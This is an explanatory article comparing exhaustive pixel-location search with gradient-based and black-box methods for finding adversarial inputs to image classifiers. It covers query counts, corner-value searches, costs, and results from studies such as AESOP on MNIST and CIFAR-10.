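# Exhaustive search over pixel locations versus gradient-based methods for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks

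## What counts as an adversarial input, and what can the searcher see?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial input is an image that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the changed version. Most research papers call this an "adversarial example". On low-resolution images, changing the colour of a single pixel is sometimes enough.

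Exhaustive search looks for such a change by trying every candidate in a finite, stated set, such as every pixel location with each of eight colours. Gradient-based methods use the network's internals to calculate which changes should help, and test only those. Other methods have no access to the internals and choose each trial based on the network's earlier outputs. The methods need very different amounts of computation, and they also differ in what a failed search means.

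### Images, scores and the margin

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each position in the grid is a pixel location, which in a colour image holds three channel values, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Most experiments on sparse changes use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*), so each image has 1,024 locations and 3,072 channel values. ImageNet photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, are much larger. Experimenters commonly resize them to 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 locations and 150,528 values.

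The network computes one score per class from these numbers, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Searching for adversarial inputs means looking for a change that makes the margin negative. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.5, so the label is correct. If changing the colour of one pixel moves those two scores to 3.7 and 3.9, the margin becomes −0.2 and the network misclassifies the picture.

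Without a constraint this would be trivial, since anyone can replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, build the constraint into their definition: the input must still resemble a valid one to a human. A program cannot easily test for that, so researchers substitute a limit that it can test. In the formulation of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, the task is to find a change δ to the image x such that

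- x + δ is still a valid image, with every value inside the allowed range;
- δ belongs to a set T of permitted changes;
- the top-scoring class of x + δ is not the correct one.

An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, while a targeted search must produce a particular one. Targeted search is harder, so figures for the two are not directly comparable. Some researchers look for the smallest change that succeeds instead of fixing T in advance. Exhaustive search suits a fixed T, provided T is finite or the searcher picks a finite part of it.

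### A little everywhere, or anything in a few places

One common choice of T lets every value in the image change, but none by more than a small amount ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image cannot record them. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the values of a panda photograph by .007, roughly the smallest step of an 8-bit encoding in the network's units, and the network labelled the result a gibbon.

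Tiny changes work because they add up. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the input values, moving n values by ε in the helpful direction shifts the score by ε × w × n, where w is the average size of a weight. For ε = 1/255 and an ImageNet-sized image, that is about 590w. A single pixel location has only three values, each of which can move by at most 1, so a location with average weights contributes at most 3w. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 1/255 shifts the score by only about 12w, while the single-pixel limit is still 3w. This comparison is rough, since real networks are not linear and a searcher would look for a location with far more influence than average, but it suggests that single-pixel changes should succeed more readily on small images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) saw that pattern in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep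 Networks*, where a few random trials at one pixel were often enough on low-resolution images, while high-resolution images took random sets of around 50 pixels.

The other choice of T is a pixel budget, k, under which at most k locations may change, each to any allowed value. A search under a pixel budget is called a sparse attack. The altered pixels are visible, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge, but the content of the picture stays the same. With a budget of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the total, their random search found adversarial versions of nearly every image they tried on two ImageNet networks.

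Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe the pixel budget geometrically. An image with three grey pixels is a point in three-dimensional space. With a budget of one pixel, the searcher can move along three perpendicular lines through that point, within the allowed range. With a budget of two, the searcher can move within three planes. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any pixel, the searcher can move anywhere within a small cube around the point.

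The shape of the set of allowed inputs affects the choice of method. The cube is convex, meaning that the point halfway between any two of its points is also in the cube. The lines do not form a convex set. If one input has only pixel A changed and another has only pixel B changed, the input halfway between them has both changed, which exceeds a budget of one. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give this lack of convexity as the reason standard gradient methods usually cannot find strong sparse changes efficiently.

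Changes can be counted in pixels or in channel values, and three changed channel values might be in one pixel or in three. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. They consider this more meaningful than counting channel values, since a broken pixel in an LED screen or a sticker on a road sign affects a location, not just its red value. Changing k channel values affects at most k pixels, so a limit of k pixels allows more changes than a limit of k channel values. On one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs), the search of Croce and colleagues caused errors on 81.0% of images with 24 pixels and on 38.3% with 24 channel values. They treat the two limits as separate problems, and readers comparing results need to check which one each paper used.

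### What the searcher can see

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For pixel search, white-box access matters because it gives the searcher the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin, or a related loss, changes with each input value. A searcher with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST also recognises "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

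Black-box searchers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. In the score-based, or soft-label, setting, they see class scores, so they can compute the margin and tell whether a failed trial came close. Searchers in the decision-based, or hard-label, setting see only the top label, so they learn only that a trial failed. *GuidedRay* (2026) works in the hard-label setting with a fixed number of queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that commercial systems deliberately withhold confidence values because of data privacy and limited resources on mobile devices.

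Early measurements show that attacks needed far more queries when the searcher saw less of the model's output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, limiting the largest change to 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries when they could see every class probability, 49,624 when they saw only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million when they saw only the label. They put the price of a million queries to one commercial service at about $2,400. According to NIST, more recent black-box techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

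Unlike most methods, exhaustive search works just as well when the searcher sees only the predicted label and not the scores. It tries every candidate either way, and the label is enough to recognise a success.

### Origins

Attacks on simpler classifiers came first. NIST traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and to a theoretical paper of 1988. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to construct adversarial inputs for neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that randomly sampling around an image was a poor way to discover them. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy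 to zero. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the optimisation to a single gradient step. In 2016 Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried a different form of random search, making strong changes at one or a few random pixels, and then added a local search guided by the network's scores. Their random version could push pixel values outside the valid range, so some of its successes may not count under a strict limit. In 2017 Su and colleagues introduced the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel and uses an evolutionary search to choose its position and colour.

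### Counting cost and success

A forward pass runs an image through the network once, from pixels to scores. A query consists of one input to the network and the output it returns, and takes one forward pass. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a comparison of sparse attacks, counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the computation of both kinds of method can be measured in forward-pass units. A white-box method that makes one forward and one backward pass per step uses three units per step, or 30,000 units for 10,000 steps, while a black-box method uses 10,000 units for 10,000 queries. These units measure computation, not running time, which also depends on the implementation.

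Two common measures of an attack's success use different denominators. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If a network classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 846 of those, the success rate is 846/940, or 90%, and the robust accuracy is 94/1,000, or 9.4%. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, or 90.6% in this example.

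### Finding one, finding all, proving that none exists

People search for adversarial inputs with different aims, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

The most common aim is to find one adversarial input for a given image. A fast heuristic works well for this, even without a sound justification, because one forward pass shows whether the network misclassifies a candidate. The search can stop once it finds a misclassified candidate.

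Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan define a critical pixel as a location where some change, with the rest of the image left alone, makes the network misclassify. Finding all the critical pixels in an image is a larger task than finding one. Someone who wants to know how likely a randomly placed dead pixel is to cause an error needs to know how many locations are vulnerable, and to which values. A search that stops at its first success can't provide this information. Letting it continue doesn't fully solve the problem, because a method that favours certain locations will return a skewed sample and won't show what it missed.

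The third aim is to prove that no adversarial input exists within the limit. A heuristic's failure to find one is weak evidence of this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks, allowing each attack to change up to 20 pixels. One gradient-based attack left 84.0% of the test images correctly classified, a random search left 61.4%, and all the main attacks together left 56.3%. Running only the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 27.7 percentage points. Even 56.3% is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it, and a lower bound requires a proof.

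Exhaustive search supplies such a proof only for the set of inputs it covers, and the available computing power limits how large that set can be. If a searcher tries all eight corner values (the colours with every channel at its minimum or maximum) at every location and finds nothing, then no single-pixel change to a corner value fools the network on that image. An intermediate colour, such as a shade of orange, still might, and so might a change to two pixels at once. Formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning about whole ranges of inputs, can cover such cases without trying them individually, although NIST lists heavy computation and poor scaling to large networks among its limits.

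## How many trials does checking every pixel take?

The simplest search for a single-pixel change is a pair of nested loops, one over locations and one over values. *AESOP* (2023), a study of one-pixel attacks on images of handwritten digits, gives the procedure in full:

1. Submit the original image and note its label.
2. Choose a location and a value, copy the original image, and put the value at that location in the copy.
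3. Submit the copy. If its label differs from the original's, save the location and the value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every location has had every value.

The loop carries on after a success, so it returns every single-pixel change that works, not just the first.

### Locations times values

Each trial costs one query, so the total is the number of locations times the number of values per location. If an image is H pixels high and W pixels wide, with c channels and m allowed values in each channel, one location can take m^c different colours, and the search needs

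Q = H × W × m^c

queries, plus one for the original image. The digit images in *AESOP* are 28 × 28 pixels with a single grey channel of 256 shades. That makes 784 × 256 = 200,704 queries. A program could skip the 784 trials that put back the shade already there, but the saving is negligible.

Searching a colour image takes many more queries because the number of possible pixel values grows exponentially with the number of channels. Three channels of 256 values give 16,777,216 colours, and trying them all at each of the 1,024 locations in a CIFAR-10 image takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ queries.

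CornerSearch, the method in Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), begins by trying only eight colours at each location. These are the corners of the RGB cube, where red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. In a grey image, it tries only black and white. With eight colours per location, a CIFAR-10 image needs 8,192 queries, about two million times fewer than trying every colour would take. A 224 × 224 image needs 401,408.

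A search for only one adversarial input can stop at the first success. If s of the Q candidates succeed and the search tries the candidates in random order, finding the first success takes (Q + 1)/(s + 1) trials on average. With 8,192 candidates, that is about 4,097 trials when one candidate works and 745 when ten do. When none works, the search takes all 8,192 trials.

These totals are a useful check on more sophisticated methods. Roith, Bungert and Wacker point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) that a method restricted to corner values on a 224 × 224 image should use fewer than 401,408 queries, since otherwise a full search would be better. Their one-pixel experiments on ImageNet allowed 10,000 queries per image on two networks and 40,000 on a third, about 2.5% and 10% of that total, although the methods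 they tested could also pick intermediate colours. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 10,000 queries already exceeds the equivalent total.

### More than one pixel

To cover every change to k pixels, the searcher has to go through every set of k locations and, for each set, every assignment of values. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k locations out of N, and each chosen location takes one of eight corner values, which gives

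Q = C(N, k) × 8^k.

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of locations. Each pair has 64 colour combinations, which makes 33,521,664 trials. Including single-pixel changes adds only 8,192 more. In an image with N pixels, going from changing k pixels to changing k + 1 multiplies the number of trials by 8(N − k)/(k + 1). For a 32 × 32 image, the second pixel multiplies it by 4,092 and the third by about 2,725.

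The times in the table below assume that the searcher's hardware classifies 10,000 images a second, regardless of size. This rate is a round number for comparison. Larger images usually take longer to classify, so the table understates how much longer they take to search than smaller ones.

| Image | Pixels changed | Values per location | Queries | Time at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey | 1 | 2 (black and white) | 1,568 | 0.2 seconds |
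| 28 × 28 grey | 1 | 256 (all) | 200,704 | 20 seconds |
| 28 × 28 grey | 2 | 256 (all) | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 23 days |
| 32 × 32 colour | 1 | 8 (corners) | 8,192 | 0.8 seconds |
| 32 × 32 colour | 1 | 16,777,216 (all) | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 20 days |
| 32 × 32 colour | 2 | 8 (corners) | 33,521,664 | 56 minutes |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3 | 8 (corners) | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ | 106 days |
| 32 × 32 colour | 5 | 8 (corners) | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 965,000 years |
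| 224 × 224 colour | 1 | 8 (corners) | 401,408 | 40 seconds |
| 224 × 224 colour | 1 | 16,777,216 (all) | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 years |
| 224 × 224 colour | 2 | 8 (corners) | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ | 93 days |

These figures are all for one image, and experimenters usually want results for hundreds or thousands. At the assumed rate, a single-pixel corner search of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about two and a quarter hours, and a two-pixel search of 1,000 images would take 39 days.

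At larger budgets, there are too many sets of locations to try, even before considering colours. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, put the number of ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 × 10¹². One trial per set would take nearly eight years, and trying every combination of black and white would take 32 trials per set, or about 250 years. Their verifier therefore analyses large groups of pixel sets at once. Experiments on sparse attacks often change well over five pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used a 20-pixel budget on CIFAR-10, for which testing only the corner values would take about 6 × 10⁵⁹ trials.

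A search can use fewer queries by keeping the best single change and then looking for a second one. On a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 8,192 + 8,184 = 16,376 queries instead of 33.5 million. The search is no longer exhaustive, because the best pair may not contain the best single change. Croce and Hein considered repeating this step pixel by pixel, but judged that it would take too much computation and depend too much on the first choices. Their method, CornerSearch, instead ranks the single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores and samples combinations from the top of the ranking. With their CIFAR-10 settings, it tries at most 10,000 two-pixel combinations, about 0.03% of the total, and leaves the rest untested if all of these fail.

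### What corner values leave out

Testing eight colours instead of all 16.8 million also makes the search incomplete, even for one pixel. The argument for testing only corner values depends on the margin changing at a constant rate as each channel value changes. If it did, the searcher could always lower the margin most by pushing each channel to one end of its range, so the lowest margin would be at a corner.

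Real networks are not linear, so the first-order prediction of a change in the margin can be wrong. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds this error. For a change to one pixel with c channels, the error is at most λc/2, where λ limits how quickly the gradient changes as that pixel's values change. For a colour pixel, the bound is 1.5λ. If that is large compared with the predicted effect, the prediction can't guarantee that any corner is the best colour, or even that the corner with the best predicted effect lowers the margin.

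A made-up example shows how a corner search can miss an adversarial input. Suppose that the margin depends on the shade t of one grey pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, according to

margin = 4(t − 0.5)² − 0.1.

At the original shade of 0.1, the margin is 0.54 and the label is correct. Black and white both raise the margin to 0.9, so both corner trials fail and make the network more confident. At mid-grey, the margin is −0.1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, all 80 shades from 88 to 167 make the network misclassify the image, but a corner search tries none of them.

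Ordinary networks can produce this shape, since many are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. As one channel value rises, different units switch on and off, so the margin follows a chain of straight segments and can be lowest where two of them meet in the middle. How often this happens has to be measured. *AESOP* suggests that single-pixel changes to digits succeed once the shade passes some threshold. If the successful shades continue to the end of the range, testing the extreme values will find one, but it will miss a band that lies wholly inside the range.

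A finer grid recovers some coverage. Sixteen evenly spaced levels per channel make 4,096 colours, which means about 4.2 million queries on a CIFAR-10 image, or seven minutes at the assumed rate, but the search still misses the values between those levels. Covering every colour that an ordinary image file can hold requires all 256 values per channel. Even that falls short of the formal definition in Deng and colleagues, where a changed pixel may take any real value in its range, because no loop can try infinitely many values.

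Purely black-and-white images, such as scanned text, are an exception. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) notes that an attacker can only invert a pixel or leave it alone. Testing only the extreme values therefore misses nothing, and one trial per location is enough. A complete single-pixel search of a 28 × 28 binary image takes 784 queries. Searching every set of five pixels is still infeasible, because each of the 2.4 × 10¹² sets needs its own trial.

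### Small changes to every pixel

Enumeration becomes impractical far sooner when the limit allows a small change to every value in the image. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this search in *GreedyPixel*. If each value can move by up to ε in whole steps of the 0–255 scale, it has 2 × 255ε + 1 possible settings. A limit of 8/255 gives 17 settings for each of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image, so there are 17³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with 3,780 digits.

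Restricting each value to the two extremes, +ε and −ε, leaves 2³⁰⁷² sign patterns, about 6 × 10⁹²⁴. A year of trials at 10,000 a second would cover every pattern for 38 channel values, which is less than 13 pixels. Hardware a thousand times faster would add only ten channel values, because each added value doubles the number of patterns.

The restriction has the same weakness as corner values under a pixel budget. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial inputs that AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, had produced under such a limit. They found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε, so nearly 30% were in between. This supports trying the extremes first, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest of the range. GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time, so one pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, which happens to be the same number as a single-pixel corner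 search. Such a pass tries only a tiny part of the 2³⁰⁷² patterns.

### Waiting time and query count

Exhaustive search works well on a graphics processor (GPU), which can classify many images at once. No trial depends on the result of another, so the searcher can prepare all the candidates in advance and submit them in large batches. *AESOP* runs its loops in parallel this way. Croce and Hein attribute CornerSearch's speed advantage over evolutionary attacks to batching, since evolutionary attacks need the results of one round of candidates before they can create the next.

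The 8,192 corner candidates for a CIFAR-10 image can be tested in 16 batches of 512. A gradient method that makes 1,000 steps on the same image must take them in order, because each step starts from the result of the last. By the measure used here, the gradient method takes less computation (3,000 forward-pass units versus 8,192), but the exhaustive search may well finish first on a GPU with room for the batches.

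The advantage shrinks as images and networks grow. On a version of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine, Croce and Hein found that their method, CornerSearch, ran about 55 times longer than SparseFool, a white-box attack. They explained that CornerSearch's running time grows with both the number of pixels and the time of a forward pass. CornerSearch changed fewer pixels, with a median of 50 compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it succeeded on 93.26% of the images, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them.

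Batching doesn't reduce the number of queries. The GPU still performs 8,192 forward passes, and some may be needless, because the results for all 512 images in a batch arrive together even if the first image succeeds. This wastes a little electricity for a researcher with a copy of the network, but for someone querying a commercial service, the number of queries can make the search impossible.

Price is one obstacle to exhaustive search. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At that minimum price, a single-pixel corner search would cost about $8 for a 32 × 32 image and $401 for a 224 × 224 image. For the smaller image, trying all pairs of pixels would cost about $33,500, and trying every colour at each single location about $17 million. The service that Ilyas and colleagues priced in 2018 charged more than twice as much per call.

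Providers also often cap the number of queries a user can make in a given period, as *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) notes. Under a hypothetical cap of 1,000 queries an hour, a corner search of one 224 × 224 image would take almost 17 days, no matter how fast the provider's hardware is.

A long search may also be detected. According to *From Head to Tail*, a provider can easily spot large numbers of similar requests and block them. *Blacklight* (2020) describes an automated defence that compares compact fingerprints of incoming images to recognise attacks that rely on repeated queries. Any two candidates in a single-pixel search differ at no more than two locations, so a monitor that looks for near-duplicates could easily detect them, whatever the order of the trials.

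## What does a complete search of single pixels find?

A researcher with a copy of the network doesn't have to worry about query limits or detection, and searching every location and shade on small grey images takes only seconds. *AESOP* ran this search with three convolutional networks on all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image and feed the results to further layers.

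| Network | Ordinary error rate | Images that one pixel can change | Share of all images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 3 × 3 filters | 0.22% | 216 | 2.16% | 18.3 seconds |
| 5 layers of 5 × 5 filters | 0.27% | 102 | 1.02% | 15.6 seconds |
| 4 layers of 7 × 7 filters | 0.33% | 96 | 0.96% | 15.0 seconds |

For each network, altering one pixel could change the label of three to ten times as many images as the network misclassified when the images were unaltered. The most accurate network was also the most vulnerable, but the three networks differ in both depth and filter size, so comparing them can't show why. For the other 98 or 99% of the images, none of the 200,704 candidates changes the label, which proves that no single-pixel change possible in an 8-bit image would change it.

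These counts can include digits that the network already got wrong, because the procedure in *AESOP* compares the new label with the network's original label rather than the correct one. The first network got 22 digits wrong, so at least 194 of its 216 vulnerable images are adversarial inputs in the strict sense, meaning that the network labeled them correctly before the pixel changed. For the other two networks, the minimums are 75 and 63.

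The times correspond to 11,000 to 13,000 trials a second, so the round figure of 10,000 is realistic for small images. Searching the whole test set took about 51 hours for the first network and 136 hours for all three.

Searching with only one shade takes much less computation. In *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, Trencseni (2019) tried turning each of the 784 locations white, on a network with 98.9% accuracy. He found 69 vulnerable images out of 10,000, not counting the 110 that the network already misclassified. That is fewer than on any network in *AESOP*, and he suggests that trying other values would reveal more. A white-only search can't find an image that fails only when a stroke gets darker, and *AESOP* found changes in both directions. But the networks differ, so the gap between 69 and 216 doesn't measure how many more vulnerable images the other 255 shades would reveal.

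### Which images are vulnerable

A complete search of test images still misses images outside the test set. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by inventing a task small enough to list every possible image. Each image showed one straight line through the centre in pure black and white. The network had to classify whether the line's angle was between 0° and 40°, a much simplified version of finding the angle of a surgical instrument in a scan.

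They generated every distinct image at five sizes, from 16 × 16 to 80 × 80 pixels, and three angle steps, for 15 sets in total. They trained five small convolutional networks on all the images in each set, and all 75 networks reached 100% accuracy. Then they flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time. The largest set held 10,998 images of 6,400 pixels each, which required about 70 million trials per network.

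All 75 networks had adversarial inputs, although they were trained on every valid image. Because the lines are symmetrical about the centre, any two images in a set differ in at least two pixels, so flipping one pixel never turns one valid image into another. Flips succeeded only when the line's angle was close to 0° or 40°, where the correct answer changes. In those images, the most vulnerable locations were mostly away from the edges of the line, so the flip hadn't hidden the information needed for the correct answer. Vulnerability fell as the images got larger.

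These results suggest that images that a single pixel can flip to another class are usually already close to a boundary between classes. They come from a toy problem and a three-layer network, and nobody has shown that the vulnerable digits in *AESOP* were also close to a boundary.

### Clusters of locations and long runs of shades

*AESOP* lists 3,949 vulnerable locations, where at least one shade changes the label. About 94.5% of them belong to a horizontal or vertical run of two or more vulnerable locations, and 39% belong to runs of six to 18.

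The shades cluster even more strongly. At 95% of the vulnerable locations, at least ten consecutive shades change the label, and a single isolated shade does so at only 0.5%. Runs this long are consistent with the threshold the paper suggests, and they allow a search to take coarse steps through the range. *AESOP* doesn't report how many runs reach either end of the range, so we can't tell whether testing only black and white would be enough.

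Vulnerable locations are also rare near the edge. The two outermost rings of pixels contain 208 of the 784 locations, or 27%, but only 3.9% of the vulnerable ones. The central 12 × 12 square has 18% of the locations and 43.5% of the vulnerable ones, so a location there is about 16 times as likely to be vulnerable as one in the two outer rings. The pattern also follows the shape of the digit. On images of the digit 1, for example, the vulnerable locations form a vertical band.

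### Skipping some of the trials

*AESOP* uses these patterns to reduce the search. The user chooses how many shades to skip, whether to skip alternate rows or columns, and how much of the edge to leave out. The table shows how many vulnerable images each version found on the three networks, and the time per image on the first network.

| Shades tested | Locations tested | First network | Second | Third | Time |
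|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | All | 216 | 102 | 96 | 18.31 seconds |
| Every 5th | All but the outer edge | 216 | 102 | 96 | 3.25 seconds |
| Every 10th | All but the outer edge | 214 | 100 | 93 | 1.69 seconds |
| Every 10th | Also skipping alternate rows | 193 | 88 | 83 | 0.85 seconds |
| Every 10th | Also skipping alternate rows and columns | 167 | 79 | 78 | 0.49 seconds |

Testing every fifth shade and leaving out the edge still found all the vulnerable images, in less than a fifth of the time a full search took. With every tenth shade, the search found 99.1% of the vulnerable images on the first network in about a tenth of the time. Skipping alternate rows as well cut the time to 1/22 of the full search but found only 89.4%.

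Skipping locations misses far more vulnerable images than skipping shades. *AESOP* had inferred that searching a 2 × 2 lattice, which skips alternate rows and columns and leaves a quarter of the locations, would still catch 94.53% of attacks, because that share of vulnerable locations lies in runs of two or more. In tests, searching the lattice found 77.3% to 81.3% of the vulnerable images. The coarser shades explain little of the shortfall. With every tenth shade, adding the lattice lost 47 images on the first network, 21 on the second and 15 on the third. Using only every 15th shade with the lattice lost no more images.

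The inference fails for two reasons, the first of which is geometric. If the lattice tests only locations where both the row and column numbers are even, it misses every horizontal run in an odd row, whether the run has two locations or 18. If a run is equally likely to be in an odd or an even row, the lattice misses a run of two or more half the time, unless there are other vulnerable locations nearby. A cluster is certain to include a tested location only if it covers all four combinations of odd and even rows and columns, as a full 2 × 2 square does.

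The inference also mixes up locations and images. The 94.53% is a share of locations, so images with large clusters dominate it. The test counts images, so an image with one vulnerable location counts as much as an image with fifty, and is much easier to miss.

A chessboard pattern would fix the geometric problem. Horizontal and vertical neighbours always have opposite colours, so testing only the white squares covers at least one pixel in every adjacent pair. This takes half the trials of a full search rather than a quarter.

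Even the best thinned search cannot prove that an image is safe from single-pixel changes. On the first network, searching every tenth shade would miss two vulnerable images, and searching the lattice would miss 49. *AESOP* derived the patterns from the same digits it used to measure the thinned search, so the percentages may be lower on other data.

### How much random trials miss

A searcher who knows nothing about the pattern can pick locations at random. If s of an image's N locations are vulnerable, the chance that m different random locations miss all of them is

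(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − s + 1)/(N − s + 1),

with one factor for each vulnerable location. For a digit with five vulnerable locations out of 784, 100 random trials give 684/784 × 683/783 × 682/782 × 681/781 × 680/780, or 50.5%. The search misses all five about half the time.

| Vulnerable locations | Chance that 100 random locations miss them all | Random locations needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
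|---|---|---|
| 1 of 784 | 87% | 745 |
| 5 of 784 | 50% | 353 |
| 30 of 1,024 | 4% | 96 |
| 22 of 50,176 | 96% | about 6,390 |

These figures assume that the first value the searcher tries at a vulnerable location works. In practice the searcher may have to try several values at each location, so the number of queries is higher.

Random sampling works well when an image has many vulnerable locations but poorly when it has few, and the searcher doesn't know in advance how many there are. If there is only one, a 95% chance of finding it requires testing 95% of the locations, so a complete search needs few additional tests.

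The formula doesn't depend on where the vulnerable locations are, so clustering doesn't affect a random search, but it does affect a search on a regular grid. Testing a random quarter of the pixels in a 28 × 28 image misses a horizontal run of five vulnerable locations about 24% of the time, while the 2 × 2 lattice misses it half the time. If the vulnerable locations form a 2 × 2 square, the random search misses them 32% of the time and the lattice never does.

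### Why neighbouring pixels share a weakness

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested whether vulnerable pixels cluster in colour images. They first ran an evolutionary one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and ResNet, a much deeper one. The attack succeeded on 2,934 images for LeNet and 1,638 for ResNet. For each success, they then made the same pixel change at a random one of the eight neighbouring locations and, in a separate test, at a random location anywhere in the image.

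The change still worked 33.1% of the time on LeNet and 31.3% on ResNet at the neighbouring location, but only 4.9% and 3.1% of the time at the random location. An attack was therefore about seven times as likely to work at a neighbouring location as at a random one on LeNet, and about ten times as likely on ResNet.

Since they didn't search for a better colour at the new location, the true share of vulnerable neighbours is probably higher than a third. But the evolutionary attack looks for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct class, so the neighbours of the pixels it finds may be more vulnerable than the neighbours of an average vulnerable pixel.

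Vargas and Su attribute the result to receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed individual units in the network. Neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units, so they argue that the weakness belongs to the patch rather than the pixel. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving a change by one pixel moves its effect on the first layer by one position and otherwise leaves it much the same. This alone would make the change work anywhere in the image, so the low success rate at random locations shows that later layers respond differently depending on where the effect arrives and what surrounds it.

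To follow a change through the layers, Vargas and Su drew what they call propagation maps. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, or feature maps, with one grid per filter. They ran the original and the changed image through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. In the formula that Vargas and Su (2020) give in the published version, the map for layer i shows, at each position,

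the largest value of |FM(i, k) − FM′(i, k)| over all filters k,

where FM is the feature map for the original image and FM′ the one for the changed image. A second version takes the average over the filters.

In a successful attack on ResNet, the effect of the changed pixel began as a small spot and spread until it strongly altered more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In one failed attack, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In two others, it spread as strongly as in the successful attack. One of these two cut the network's confidence in the correct class from 99% to 52%, while the other cut it only from 100% to 99%.

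They then averaged the maps over 1,000 attempts on ResNet, of which 318 succeeded. Successful changes tended to lie closer to the centre of the image, as in *AESOP*, but the average size of the effect in each layer was very similar for successes and failures. The maps show how one pixel can influence a network's whole output, but they don't predict which pixel will change the label, so the searcher still has to run each changed image through the network.

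### Colour images and newer networks

No published search has tried all 16.8 million colours at every location of a colour image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues came closest in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (2025). They visited all 1,024 locations of CIFAR-10 images and chose a colour at each with an evolutionary search of 40 queries, or 40,960 queries per image.

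The scan found a vulnerable location in 28.5% of images on ResNet18, 32.1% on Network in Network and 60.0% on VGG16, all of them convolutional networks. These rates are far higher than the 1 to 2% on digits. The most accurate network was the least vulnerable here, but the order was reversed in *AESOP*, so neither result supports a general rule relating accuracy to vulnerability.

The scan covered every location but not every colour, so it missed many vulnerable pixels. On average it found 23 to 32 per vulnerable image. Zhao and colleagues' own method, an evolutionary search that penalises candidates for crowding together, used about half as many queries and found 37 to 42. Neither method is complete, so both figures are minimums. Ten runs of the ordinary one-pixel attack found vulnerable locations in about the same share of images, but only one to three different locations per image. An attack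 built to find one adversarial input can therefore give a good estimate of how many images are vulnerable while missing most of the vulnerable pixels.

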